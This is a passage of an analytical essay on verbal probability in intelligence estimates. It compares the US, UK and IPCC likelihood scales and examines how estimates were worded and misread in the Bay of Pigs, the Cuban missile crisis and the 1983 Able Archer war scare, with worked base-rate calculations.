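On average, the highest and lowest readings of a phrase were 64 points apart. A single unusual answer can widen that gap, so it overstates how much most participants disagreed. They were also reading a second language, which may explain part of the trouble with "remote chance". Each participant was fairly consistent, giving the same number 84% of the time when a phrase came up again. Dhami and colleagues also tried replacing the phrases with lines of varying darkness or thickness, but these did no better.

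Neither survey tested anyone in a crisis or measured a decision. The Dutch participants had no time limit, and the questionnaires asked for a number, whereas a minister who hears "a serious possibility" may feel alarmed without ever thinking of a number. Wark's policy officers were staff, not the leaders they served, and Dhami and colleagues had no access to decision-makers. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, also warn that readers may interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious they think the consequences would be. If so, people may not interpret "unlikely" the same way in a warning about a nuclear attack as in a questionnaire about insurgents. A survey also cannot show how often a misreading would change a decision, which depends on the decision threshold, or how often a leader would ask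 what a phrase meant, as the State Department's reader did in 1951.

### Three scales compared

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set out the US intelligence agencies' scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). Britain's "probability yardstick" comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose team sets standards for more than 1,700 government analysts, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, uses a third scale. It is a useful contrast because IPCC reports take years to prepare, while intelligence analysts may have to use their scales overnight.

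| Term | US (ICD 203) | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95% to just under 100% | not used ("virtually certain" is 99–100%) |
| Very likely (UK: highly likely) | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | no term | 33–66% |
| Realistic possibility | not used | 40% to just under 50% | not used |
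| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely (UK: highly unlikely) | 5–20% | 10–20% | 0–10% |
| Remote (UK: remote chance) | 1–5% | above 0 to 5% | not used ("exceptionally unlikely" is 0–1%) |
| Probabilities with no term | below 1%, above 99% | 5–10%, 20–25%, 35–40%, 50–55%, 75–80%, 90–95% | none |

A 60% chance is "likely" to an American or British analyst but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's main scale. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the American scale, "highly unlikely" on the British one and just "unlikely" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges overlap because each term sets a limit. "Likely" means at least 66%, so it includes a 97% chance, although IPCC authors are supposed to choose the most informative wording.

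The British scale has six gaps between its terms. PHIA marks most of the figures as approximate, so an analyst who thinks 22% can presumably round it up or down. Even odds are harder to express, because "realistic possibility" stops short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%. An analyst who believes the chances are exactly even has to lean one way or explain the judgment in other words. The Dutch results suggest that "realistic possibility" is a poor choice in any case, since readers may take it to mean more likely than not.

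A leader who knows the ranges may still not know what to do. In the border town, where evacuation is the better choice above a 10% chance of attack, the American "very unlikely" covers both 6%, when the leader should leave people in their homes, and 18%, when the leader should evacuate. The British "highly unlikely" would tell the leader to evacuate, but only because its range happens to start at 10%. None of the scales is fine enough for a threshold of 0.1%. The British "remote chance" extends up to 5%, and the American scale has nothing below 1%.

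An analyst could avoid these problems by giving a number. PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and it worries that readers would take "55%" as more precise than it is. In their guidance for the IPCC, Mastrandrea and colleagues instead prefer that authors with enough information give a range such as 90–95%, or a full probability distribution, without the words. They also suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the group discussion, since groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. If Kent's Board had done this in 1951, the members would have learned that their estimates ranged from 20% to 80% before they agreed on a phrase.

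### How each scale handles confidence

All three bodies separate likelihood from analytic confidence, but they base confidence on different things. In the United States, the requirement to state confidence grew out of intelligence failures. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was one of several National Intelligence Estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress ordered checks on how analysts expressed uncertainty, and the 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state how confident they were and why.

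Under the current version, analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well they understand the topic. ODNI does not define what separates high confidence from moderate or low, but it forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have moderate confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader may confuse the two and be left with a vague sense that an attack might happen.

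British analysts rate their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low after scoring it on the information behind it, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. They also state what is still uncertain and, where appropriate, how they could become more confident. That statement is often more useful to a leader than the rating, because "low" might mean either that the sources are poor, which can be a reason to wait, or that the situation is changing by the hour.

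The IPCC has five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which depend on how good the evidence is and how much agreement there is within it and among experts. Agreement is close to what Friedman and Zeckhauser call the range of reasonable opinion, which the British criteria don't include. The IPCC's levels don't indicate how soon new evidence might change the judgment, but that matters less for a report on the climate than for one on a troop movement.

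The IPCC tells its authors to state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high, and they then need not mention confidence. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should describe only the evidence and the agreement. Readers can therefore assume that "likely" in an IPCC report is based on good evidence, but an American or British analyst may use the same word with low confidence. Under the IPCC's rule, McNamara should have described the incomplete search for warheads in Cuba instead of calling it "extremely unlikely" that the missiles were ready. That would have been more honest about the evidence, but Kennedy would still have needed some idea of the odds, so the rule suits scientists better than crisis advisers.

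*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026), a paper by a researcher at the BND Methodology Lab in Germany, proposes using confidence to adjust the likelihood itself. The estimate starts at the base rate and moves toward the analyst's own view, and it may move further the more confident the analyst is. If 2% of similar alerts end in an attack and an analyst with thin evidence says 30%, the leader would hear a figure much closer to 2%. This gives the leader one number that already allows for weak evidence, and it should restrain analysts who forget base rates. But a leader who hears only that number could not tell a routine alert from an alarming one with poor sources, and it would be worth sending another reconnaissance flight only in the second case.

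### Revisions and everyday use

The official scales have changed little. PHIA published its guidance in March 2025 and has not updated it since. Dhami and colleagues had already used its ranges in a paper they submitted in January 2024. ODNI has amended ICD 203 to strengthen the office that hears analysts' complaints and to require annual training, but did not change the scale. The IPCC was still using its 2010 framework when *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) examined how the panel's authors applied it in three special reports. Critics had already complained that authors used it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales for evidence, confidence and likelihood were unclear.

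British analysts are supposed to use the yardstick and to explain any other probability language they use. In its common standards, PHIA (2025) also asks them to attach a timeframe to each judgment, which deals with the problem Wark found with the phrase "next few years". Defence Intelligence, part of Britain's defence ministry, has explained the yardstick to the public because its Twitter updates on the war in Ukraine use terms such as "realistic possibility".

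American practice may be looser. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst recalls writing or editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the ICD 203 framework. This is one person's recollection, in an article arguing for a new framework. The proposed one would have four categories instead of seven, including "possible", defined as 30–50%, though Kent had spent years trying to stop people using that word for a particular range of odds.

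The former analyst makes a stronger complaint about format, arguing that much of the best intelligence work reaches policymakers on the spot, by email or telephone, when nobody is likely to consult a seven-point scale. In a crisis, leaders get even more of their advice that way.

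## The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy spent nearly two weeks deciding how to respond. Historians can follow the advice he received in unusual detail because he secretly taped many of his meetings and the government has released many of the written estimates. He had run into trouble with an estimate about Cuba the year before, when the CIA wanted to land a brigade of Cuban exiles there to overthrow Fidel Castro.

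### A "fair chance" of overthrowing Castro

Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to judge the CIA's plan. Their answer of February 1961, which the State Department published as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, has 17 conclusions, and the "fair chance of ultimate success" comes in the last. In earlier conclusions, the chiefs called the brigade's supply arrangements "marginal at best" and warned that the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising or the brigade got substantial reinforcements. They assessed the landing itself favourably, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for confidence about toppling Castro.

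Brigadier General David Gray led the committee that studied the plan for the chiefs. In the Harvard teaching case *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, Bates and Rosenbloom (1998) report that the CIA's lack of organisation shocked the committee, and that the chiefs toned down the committee's doubts. The chiefs saw themselves as briefing officers on somebody else's operation and thought it impertinent to volunteer an opinion. Gray later said that his committee had expected people to read "a fair chance" as "not too good". Kennedy's new officials did not know that the chiefs were holding back, which helps explain why he took the phrase as an endorsement.

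A number might have prevented this, but only if it had reached Kennedy. Later that month, three officers inspected the exiles' training camp in Guatemala. They estimated the chance of surprising Castro at about 15% and reported that the invasion would fail without surprise. If they were right about both, the plan had at most about a 15% chance of success, half the 30% that Gray later said he had meant. The chiefs then told Kennedy that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

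The plan also changed after the chiefs had assessed it. They had studied a landing near the city of Trinidad, close to mountains where the exiles could join existing guerrillas if things went badly. In March Kennedy asked for a quieter site, and the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs, which lay among swamps about 80 miles from those mountains. The chiefs still preferred Trinidad, but senior civilians seem to have overlooked this. According to Friedman, high-ranking officials kept citing the chiefs' judgment in the weeks of debate that followed, but by mid-March they were applying it to a different plan. Castro's forces killed or captured most of the roughly 1,400 exiles in April.

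### The estimate of 19 September

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping far more military equipment to Cuba, and the US intelligence agencies prepared a Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 85-3-62, on its purpose. They concluded that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Castro from an American attack. In the one paragraph of their conclusions that deals with nuclear missiles (CIA, 1992), the agencies wrote that the Soviets could gain "considerable military advantage" from medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba or from a submarine base, and that the base was more likely than the missiles. Either would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would suggest that Moscow had become far more willing to take risks.

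The paragraph contains no odds. It ranks the missiles as less likely than the submarine base, but the ranking would be the same at 1% and 2% as at 30% and 40%. "Incompatible with Soviet practice" is a reason to think missiles unlikely, but readers had to decide how unlikely. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, had spent years asking colleagues to be clearer about how likely things were. He later summarized the original judgment as "highly unlikely", a phrase that appears in neither the published conclusions nor his own table of odds.

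How much this mattered depended on the decision. Nobody would have bombed Cuba because of a 10% chance of nuclear missiles, but a 10% chance was a good reason to send more reconnaissance flights. A 1% chance might not have justified the risk, because the Soviets were installing anti-aircraft missiles that could shoot the planes down.

The CIA's director, John McCone, thought the agencies were wrong. He had told a group of senior officials on 10 August that the Soviets would take the risk of installing missiles. In October his deputy, General Marshall Carter, told Kennedy that McCone could not understand why the Soviets were building such heavy defences in Cuba unless there was something else there to defend. This was a good argument but not a conclusive one, because the Soviets might have sent the defences simply to protect Castro. Suppose an analyst had started by putting the chance of nuclear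 missiles at 5%, and thought such heavy defences three times as likely if missiles were coming as if they weren't. The analyst should then have raised the estimate to about 14%, which is still "unlikely" but almost three times the original figure.

McCone's dissent doesn't appear in the published conclusions, but it did reach policymakers. Secretary of State Dean Rusk recalled it as soon as he saw the photographs. McCone was confident in his minority view and the agreed document contradicted it, but neither gave odds, so policymakers couldn't easily tell how far apart the two were.

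### Kent's defence and his critics

Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, admitted that the estimate was wrong but denied that his analysts had handled the evidence badly. The CIA's inspector general had found eight reports from observers in Cuba that might have pointed to nuclear missiles. Kent thought only two or three of them should have raised doubts, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. There were over a thousand other reports, and aerial photographs had repeatedly shown that observers on the ground were mistaken. Lacking direct evidence, the analysts relied on Soviet behaviour in earlier crises, which had been cautious. Kent believed they missed the decision to deploy the missiles because they could not believe that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would make such a mistake.

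Kent also explained why the analysts had not simply warned of the worst. Listing every terrible thing an enemy might do protects an analyst from congressional investigators, but Kent thought readers would either tire of the warnings and ignore the one that mattered, or take fright and do something drastic. He objected just as strongly to analysts who avoid a judgment by saying that the Soviets might do this or might do that and only time will tell.

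He was right about both, and an agency that issues dozens of estimates a year runs a serious risk of being ignored if it raises too many false alarms. But an analyst can warn of the worst case without predicting it. The agencies could have written that the Soviets would probably not install missiles, that there was perhaps one chance in ten that they would, and that the consequences would be grave enough to justify a close watch. This would have added one sentence to the estimate without committing the agencies to anything they didn't believe.

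Kent's defence of not revising the estimate has a similar weakness. He thought the new evidence from late September and early October would at most have justified softening "highly unlikely" and noting a new uncertainty, which would hardly have stirred the government into "crash action". He may well have been right, but a president needs much less evidence to order another flight than to order an attack. Kent added that his office would not normally reissue an estimate to raise "probably" to "almost certainly", because other reports carried the daily news. By his own table, that change cuts the chance of being wrong from one in four to about one in fourteen, which would be well worth knowing before a risky operation.

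Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a reassessment in the CIA's journal, accepts much of Kent's account but objects that the analysts never examined their main assumption, that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro and would therefore expect an attack if it installed missiles. According to Smith, Khrushchev thought he could avoid an attack because the missiles would be ready to fire before the Americans found them, which would make attacking too dangerous. Smith thinks the analysts should have stated the assumption so that readers could judge it, though he concedes that this might not have changed anyone's view of Khrushchev.

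Smith also notes that since the 1990s policymakers have increasingly asked for several plausible scenarios, including unlikely ones with grave consequences. Kent would have disliked this, with some reason, because listing scenarios without odds is close to saying that the Soviets might do this or might do that.

One outcome cannot show whether McCone was a better forecaster than Kent's office. The Soviet leadership's decision was surprising, and McCone may have made other bold predictions that failed. The clearer fault in the September estimate is that nobody can tell what probability it expressed.

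### The briefing of 16 October

By the morning of 16 October, the question had changed from what the Soviets might do to what they had already done. Arthur Lundahl and Sidney Graybeal could answer part of this well because they had photographs and measurements, and they were careful about what they didn't know. According to the John F. Kennedy Library transcript, Graybeal told the president that they had looked "very hard" for nuclear warheads and found nothing, and that "the unknown factor" was whether the Soviet crews had checked their equipment since it arrived. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked about a fortified building outside Havana that might hold warheads, Lundahl replied that he could not tell from photographs alone.

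McNamara based his judgment of "extremely unlikely" on the lack of a fence as well as on the missing warheads. He found it inconceivable that the Soviets would leave nuclear warheads on unfenced ground, so he reasoned that they must be storing them somewhere else that the analysts had not found.

The failure to find a warhead store was weak evidence that there were no warheads, because the search was incomplete. Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the photographs covered about 80% of the island. Suppose someone had started with a 50% estimate that usable warheads were within reach of the missiles. If the warheads were equally likely to be anywhere in Cuba, and the analysts could recognise every store they photographed, finding none would lower the estimate to about 17%. If they could recognise only half of the stores, it would fall to about 38%. Lowering it to 5% would have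 required a search with about a 95% chance of finding the warheads if they were there.

The fence was additional evidence, but McNamara was assuming that the Soviets would guard warheads in Cuba as strictly as he expected. Graybeal later told WGBH that the analysts knew how the Soviets operated these missiles at home, but not how they would operate them in a country like Cuba. Later in the same meeting, McNamara called it conceivable but not likely that the warheads were still in the Soviet Union. So he thought they were probably on the island, in a place nobody had found, and he could not know how long it would take to bring them to the missiles.

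That evening Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked how they really knew what the missiles were, since a bad guess would be "really catastrophic". McNamara answered that he had spent much of the day with his experts trying to prove that these were not medium-range missiles, and had failed. Trying to disprove a judgment is a good way to test it, but the transcripts show no sign that anyone did this with the judgment about warheads.

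Kennedy seems to have relied less on McNamara's estimate than on Taylor's doubts. In the morning he asked whether they had two weeks before the missiles were ready. Taylor again doubted that they would ever know, and added that one site might already be operational. That evening Carter said that the missiles could be "fully operational within two weeks", but agreed when somebody pointed out that a single missile could be ready much sooner. His estimate covered the whole group of sites, while a president who feared losing a city would want to know when the first missile could fire. Kennedy had already concluded that they probably couldn't wait two weeks, and had told his advisers to start preparing an attack.

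After the Cold War, Soviet officers and archives provided much of the information the briefers had lacked. Nuclear warheads had been in Cuba since early October, so McNamara was right to think they had probably arrived. He may also have been right that no missile was ready on 16 October, since the crews were still setting up. But he could infer very little from the failure to find a warhead store. By 21 October the analysts were more cautious. In a memorandum reproduced in the CIA's *Crisis, 16-28 October 1962*, they reported that they still had no evidence of a working warhead store, but that "one must assume" the weapons could be there. By then they also considered two of the launch sites operational.

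Later discoveries showed that some 40,000 Soviet troops were on the island, about four times as many as American intelligence believed at the time. They had tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons for use against an invading army. In the released transcripts of 16 October, Kennedy's advisers discuss an invasion at length, but none of them estimates the chance that Soviet troops would have such weapons. Better wording could not have helped convey this danger, because nobody had thought to estimate it.

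### Ninety percent of the known missiles

On Sunday 21 October Kennedy met Taylor, McNamara, Attorney General Robert Kennedy and General Walter Sweeney, who would command any air strike. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), the president was told that a Soviet ship had made enough trips to deliver about 48 missiles, and that the Americans had located about 30. Sweeney was certain the strike would be "successful" but did not expect it to destroy all the known missiles. Taylor said the best they could offer was to destroy 90% of them.

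Destroying 90% of the 30 known missiles would leave three, plus the 18 that nobody had found, for a total of 21 out of 48. A strike that its commander called successful would therefore leave about 44% of the missiles intact. If each known missile independently had a 90% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all 30 was 0.9^30, or about 4%.

The attacks would not have been independent. Bad weather or an early warning could have spoiled many of them together, and in good conditions nearly all might have succeeded. That makes the chance of every attack succeeding higher than 4%, but it also makes it more likely that many would have failed.

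But not every surviving missile could have been fired at once. The 18 missing missiles would have needed launchers, and the Americans had located 36 of the roughly 40 launchers they thought were in Cuba. The CIA believed that between 8 and 12 missiles were operational. If these were all among the known missiles, and each had a 10% chance of surviving, there was a 57% to 72% chance that at least one would survive. Crews needed two and a half to four hours' notice to fire a missile, with the countdown taking the last 20 to 40 minutes. The second wave of aircraft would give 40 minutes' warning, so a crew that had finished its other preparations might have been able to fire before the planes arrived.

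Two other records of the same day contain the figure of 90%, but with different meanings. The Joint Chiefs met at one o'clock, after Taylor had returned from the White House. In the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Taylor asks what the "chances" were of getting the known targets, though it isn't clear whether the question was his own or Kennedy's. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, answers "90 percent". In McCone's memorandum about the White House meeting, Taylor and McNamara tell Kennedy that they can't be absolutely sure of destroying all the missiles, and indicate "a 90 per cent probability".

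| Record | What the 90% describes | What would follow if this were correct |
|---|---|---|
| White House notes | The share of known missiles destroyed | About 3 known missiles survive, plus 18 unlocated ones |
| Joint Chiefs' notes | The chance of "getting the known targets" | If this means all of them, a 90% chance that no known missile survives, but 18 unlocated ones do |
| McCone's memorandum | The chance of destroying all the missiles | A 90% chance that no missile survives anywhere in Cuba |

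A 90% chance of destroying all 30 known missiles would have required each attack to have about a 99.6% chance of success. McCone's version is even less plausible, because no plan could be 90% sure of destroying 18 missiles that nobody had located. McCone had reported the shipping evidence for those missiles, so he was probably abbreviating. The chiefs' notes may be abbreviated too, because somebody made them by hand from transcripts in 1976. The White House notes are the most precise about what the number referred to, and they fit Taylor's remark on 16 October that a strike would "never be a 100 percent". But a reader with only McCone's memorandum would think that Kennedy had turned down a strike with a 90% chance of destroying every missile.

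### What the figure did to Kennedy's decision

The 90% figure is more likely to have confirmed Kennedy's choice of a blockade over an air strike than to have caused it. Taylor had already warned him on 16 October that some missiles would survive an air strike, and later in that meeting Kennedy still said, "we're going to take out these, uh, missiles". By the time the Joint Chiefs met on 21 October, Kennedy's speech to the nation was fixed for Monday evening, and the Chiefs were discussing how soon afterwards a naval blockade would begin.

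Robert Kennedy gave two reasons against the strike on 21 October. It would be "a Pearl Harbor type of attack", and it might provoke a Soviet military response that ended in general nuclear war. He wanted to begin with the blockade and "play for the breaks". Neither reason depended on the 90% figure, because even a strike that destroyed every missile would have been a surprise attack and would have killed Soviet soldiers. Taylor evidently thought the moral argument had won. He told the other chiefs that a "Pearl Harbor complex" had affected the people at the White House.

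The figure did strengthen the second argument. Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara all said that more strikes would have to follow because the first would leave missiles behind, and that these would inevitably lead to an invasion. Kennedy therefore could not treat the strike as a short, limited operation. McCone consulted former President Dwight Eisenhower that day, who agreed from his wartime experience that air strikes were never completely conclusive. Eisenhower considered a surprise attack the best military option but opposed it on wider grounds. Vice President Lyndon Johnson preferred an unannounced strike, but reluctantly came to support the blockade after learning, among other things, that Eisenhower supported it.

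The moral argument and the fear of escalation probably influenced Kennedy more than the exact percentage, though he doesn't rank his reasons in any of these records. He also ordered the military to be ready to carry out the strike on Monday morning or at any time that week. If he had gone ahead, it would have mattered a great deal whether he expected 21 missiles to survive or thought that probably none would.

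### The odds of war

In the discussions of 16 October, Kennedy's advisers talked about the danger of war without putting a number on it. McNamara thought it almost certain that an attack would bring a Soviet military response somewhere in the world. Rusk said that they had never really believed Khrushchev would fight a general nuclear war over Cuba, but that they could be "utterly wrong". Rusk did put a number on the chance that Castro would break with Moscow if he understood the danger he was in. He thought it was possibly one in a hundred, which he considered enough to justify thinking about sending Castro a message.

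The best-known odds of war come from later recollections. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, wrote in a 1965 biography that after the crisis Kennedy put the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war at between one in three and even. Kennedy had died two years before the book appeared and could not explain what he had meant. Bundy gave a much lower figure in a 1988 book, suggesting that the risk of the crisis turning nuclear might have been up to one in a hundred.

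The two men may have been estimating different events. "All the way to war" could mean any fighting between American and Soviet forces, while Bundy was writing about nuclear weapons. Both figures could then be right, but only if a war over Cuba had no more than about a 3% chance of becoming nuclear, which is hard to believe now that we know about the tactical weapons. If Kennedy did mean nuclear war, his estimate and Bundy's were far apart.

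The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence for Bundy's estimate over Kennedy's. If both figures referred to nuclear war, and Kennedy's is taken as 40%, peace was 60% likely on his estimate and 99% likely on Bundy's. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible should now favour Bundy's, but only by about 62 to 38. Hindsight may also have affected both men, since Kennedy had just come through the crisis and Bundy was looking back after a quarter of a century without a nuclear war. Neither figure is evidence of what anyone told the president while he was deciding.

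Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies the risk of nuclear war, argues that an estimate of that risk is useful even if it could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He would accept a yearly risk of one in a hundred million, roughly the risk of an asteroid causing human extinction. At 1% a year, a nuclear war would be more likely than not within about 70 years. Bundy's figure is much lower than Kennedy's, but it still means that the world may have faced as much risk in thirteen days as it would in a full year at that 1% rate.

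## Able Archer 83 and false warnings of attack

In November 1983 the Soviet Union put some of its air forces on alert while NATO rehearsed a nuclear war, and most American officials noticed little unusual until it was over. During the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, both governments knew they were in danger. American officials later disagreed about whether Soviet leaders had really feared an attack in 1983, and historians still do.

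### The exercise and the Soviet alert

Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise, in which headquarters practised sending orders while few troops moved. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded Western Europe with the help of chemical weapons, and NATO eventually answered with nuclear strikes. The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. (Many accounts have it starting on 2 November, which a letter reprinted in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) corrects from a US Air Force report.)

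The exercise came at a tense time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that these would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. They had overestimated the missile's range, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The Board, which is independent of the intelligence agencies, spent a year reviewing the episode.

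Parts of the exercise were new. A British summary in an *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the US government's official documentary history, describes new message formats for the move to nuclear war and a script in which forces passed through each stage of alert instead of starting at the highest. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that the manoeuvres leading up to Able Archer included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers, and that some aircraft crews practised taxiing out of their hangars with dummy warheads.

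The Soviet response was much larger than in earlier years. According to the Board, Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and commanders in East Germany and Poland put air units on 30-minute readiness. They suspended nearly all other flights from 4 to 10 November, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. But American intelligence found no sign of the general mobilisation it expected before a major war.

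### Operation RYaN

RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet programme to collect signs that the West was about to strike. Soviet intelligence went on alert for such signs in 1981, according to *A Cold War Conundrum*, by the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer. In February 1983 the KGB sent a list of them to some of its stations inside Soviet embassies. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Simon Miles, describes signs the programme was meant to watch for, including unusually full car parks, officials leaving dinners abruptly, big blood drives, museums closing to move their treasures and the mass slaughter of livestock.

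Most of these things also happen in peacetime, and many officers knew it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that residencies had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. His own residency ignored the orders until it became clear that Moscow was serious about them. He never believed in the threat himself, but he later thought that some reports the residency sent in the summer of 1983 might have added to the alarm.

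The programme could therefore produce evidence for its own premise. Headquarters suspected an attack and told officers to look for signs of one. Officers who looked were bound to find some, and had to report them. Headquarters then had alarming reports from several capitals, which seemed to justify asking for more. The Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle". Headquarters had little way of knowing how often the same signs had appeared in quiet years, because nobody had been recording things like full car parks then. But Gordievsky could describe only what happened in London, and it is much less clear that the reports frightened anyone who could order an attack.

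RYaN also involved a computer model, though the evidence about it conflicts. According to the Board, the KGB had been running it since 1979. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 for its combined military, economic and political power, and used 40,000 weighted items of data to score the Soviet Union against it. The KGB's experts thought their country would be safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The KGB reportedly sent the results each month to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee.

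Miles found a much less advanced project in the files of the Stasi, the East German security service. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. The KGB kept the project in a research institute and did not settle on its final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Both accounts may be right, since the Board mostly described a model of the balance of power, while the Stasi files describe a system for processing indicators.

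Even if the model worked as the Board thought, a score of 45 measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. The KGB had assumed that the United States would be tempted to strike once it was far enough ahead, and data about the Soviet budget or labour force could not test that assumption. The Board suspected that the model's precision appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. But the Board found no evidence that they had tied any military plan to the score, and some officials were openly sceptical. One of them, Vadim Zagladin, pointed out that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for a Soviet attack.

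### What a warning sign is worth

A numerical example shows the weakness of a programme like RYaN most clearly. Suppose that on any given day there is one chance in 10,000 that an attack is coming, and that warning signs appear before 90% of real attacks but also on 5% of ordinary days. These figures are invented, since nobody has a record of nuclear attacks to base them on. Over a million such days, the result would be as follows.

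| | Attack coming | No attack coming |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 100 | 999,900 |
| Days with warning signs | 90 | 49,995 |

Signs appear on 50,085 days, and an attack is coming on only 90 of them, so the chance of an attack, given the signs, is about 0.2%. Someone who heard that the signs precede 90% of attacks might easily think an attack was 90% likely.

The signs still make an attack about 18 times as likely as before. A 0.2% chance could justify a modest precaution, but it could hardly justify a pre-emptive strike, which would start a needless nuclear war about 998 times in 1,000. The chance of an attack also depends heavily on the base rate. If a severe crisis had already raised it to one in 100, the same signs would raise it to about 15%.

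Ordering officers to report whatever they find makes each report less informative. If they then report signs of an attack on half of all ordinary days instead of 5%, the chance of an attack after a report falls to about 0.02%, barely higher than it was before the report.

Several reports can mislead even more than one. Three independent signs, each as strong as the one above, would raise the chance of a nuclear attack from one in 10,000 to about 37%. But if three residencies are all reporting because of the same telegram from Moscow, their reports may be worth little more than one. An analyst who treated them as independent would estimate the chance of an attack at 37% when it was still close to 0.2%.

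### Perroots and the alert

On the morning of 5 November, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, read an intercept report about the Soviet alert in East Germany. Soviet commanders had ordered fighter-bomber divisions to arm one squadron in each regiment, which could have meant at least 108 aircraft. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the readiness of their own forces. Perroots said they should watch carefully, but there was too little evidence to justify raising readiness.

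He learned more on 2 December, when another report described an alert in a second Soviet air army that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In a January 1989 memorandum, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, he wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this in November. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits him with ignoring a warning that the Soviet Union had gone on high nuclear alert, but by his own account he had received no such warning. In War on the Rocks (2021), Miles argues that even the later evidence does not prove that crews loaded live nuclear weapons.

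Perroots's answer to Minter was sensible, but his reasoning was questionable. He treated higher readiness as a precaution that needed more evidence of danger, but it could also have created danger if the Soviets mistook it for preparation to attack. Gordievsky later reported that analysts in Moscow expected any attack to come when NATO was at an alert stage called State Orange, which NATO was simulating when Minter asked his question. If American crews had actually begun arming aircraft, Soviet intelligence would have seen what it had been told to look for. Stronger evidence of Soviet fear might therefore have been a better reason to leave American forces as they were.

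CIA and warning officials who commented on Perroots's memorandum noted the paradox that he thought he had made "a correct judgment but for the wrong reasons". The Board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Both remarks are fair, and Perroots deserves credit for raising the problem himself.

### From London to the White House

The British passed Gordievsky's reports to Washington, and in March 1984 they gave the Americans a paper on Soviet fears. Some American officials suspected the Foreign Office of trying to make President Ronald Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles. Britain's ambassador raised the matter with the State Department, but he was unclear about the events, and the aide who knew them best was abroad. A State Department intelligence officer then wrote a sceptical account of the events to "discourage the British", as he put it.

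Caution was reasonable because Gordievsky knew what Moscow was asking its officers to find but not what the Politburo believed, and he had not heard of the military alert. But the officials seem to have judged the British by their motives and manner, which had little to do with whether the warning was true.

The agencies gave their agreed answer in a Special National Intelligence Estimate of 18 May 1984. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation". They reasoned that a government expecting an attack would have alerted far more than selected air units. The argument was reasonable, but it depended on how well they could observe the other units. According to the Board, analysts had assumed that units they had no information about had not raised their readiness.

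They also admitted to having inadequate information about the outlook of the Soviet leaders. Deep in the text they called it "conceivable" that the war talk reflected genuine worry. A busy reader would have come away with "believe strongly", which does not distinguish how likely the judgment was to be right from the analysts' confidence in it. Sherman Kent had treated "we believe" as another way of writing "probably", or about 75%. If that was the meaning here, there was one chance in four that Soviet leaders did fear an attack. If "strongly" raised the figure to 95%, there was one in twenty. Either would have justified a cheap precaution such as the one Perroots suggested, which was to move the exercise away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November. (The holiday had helped to hide the alert, because nobody expected Soviet pilots to be flying.)

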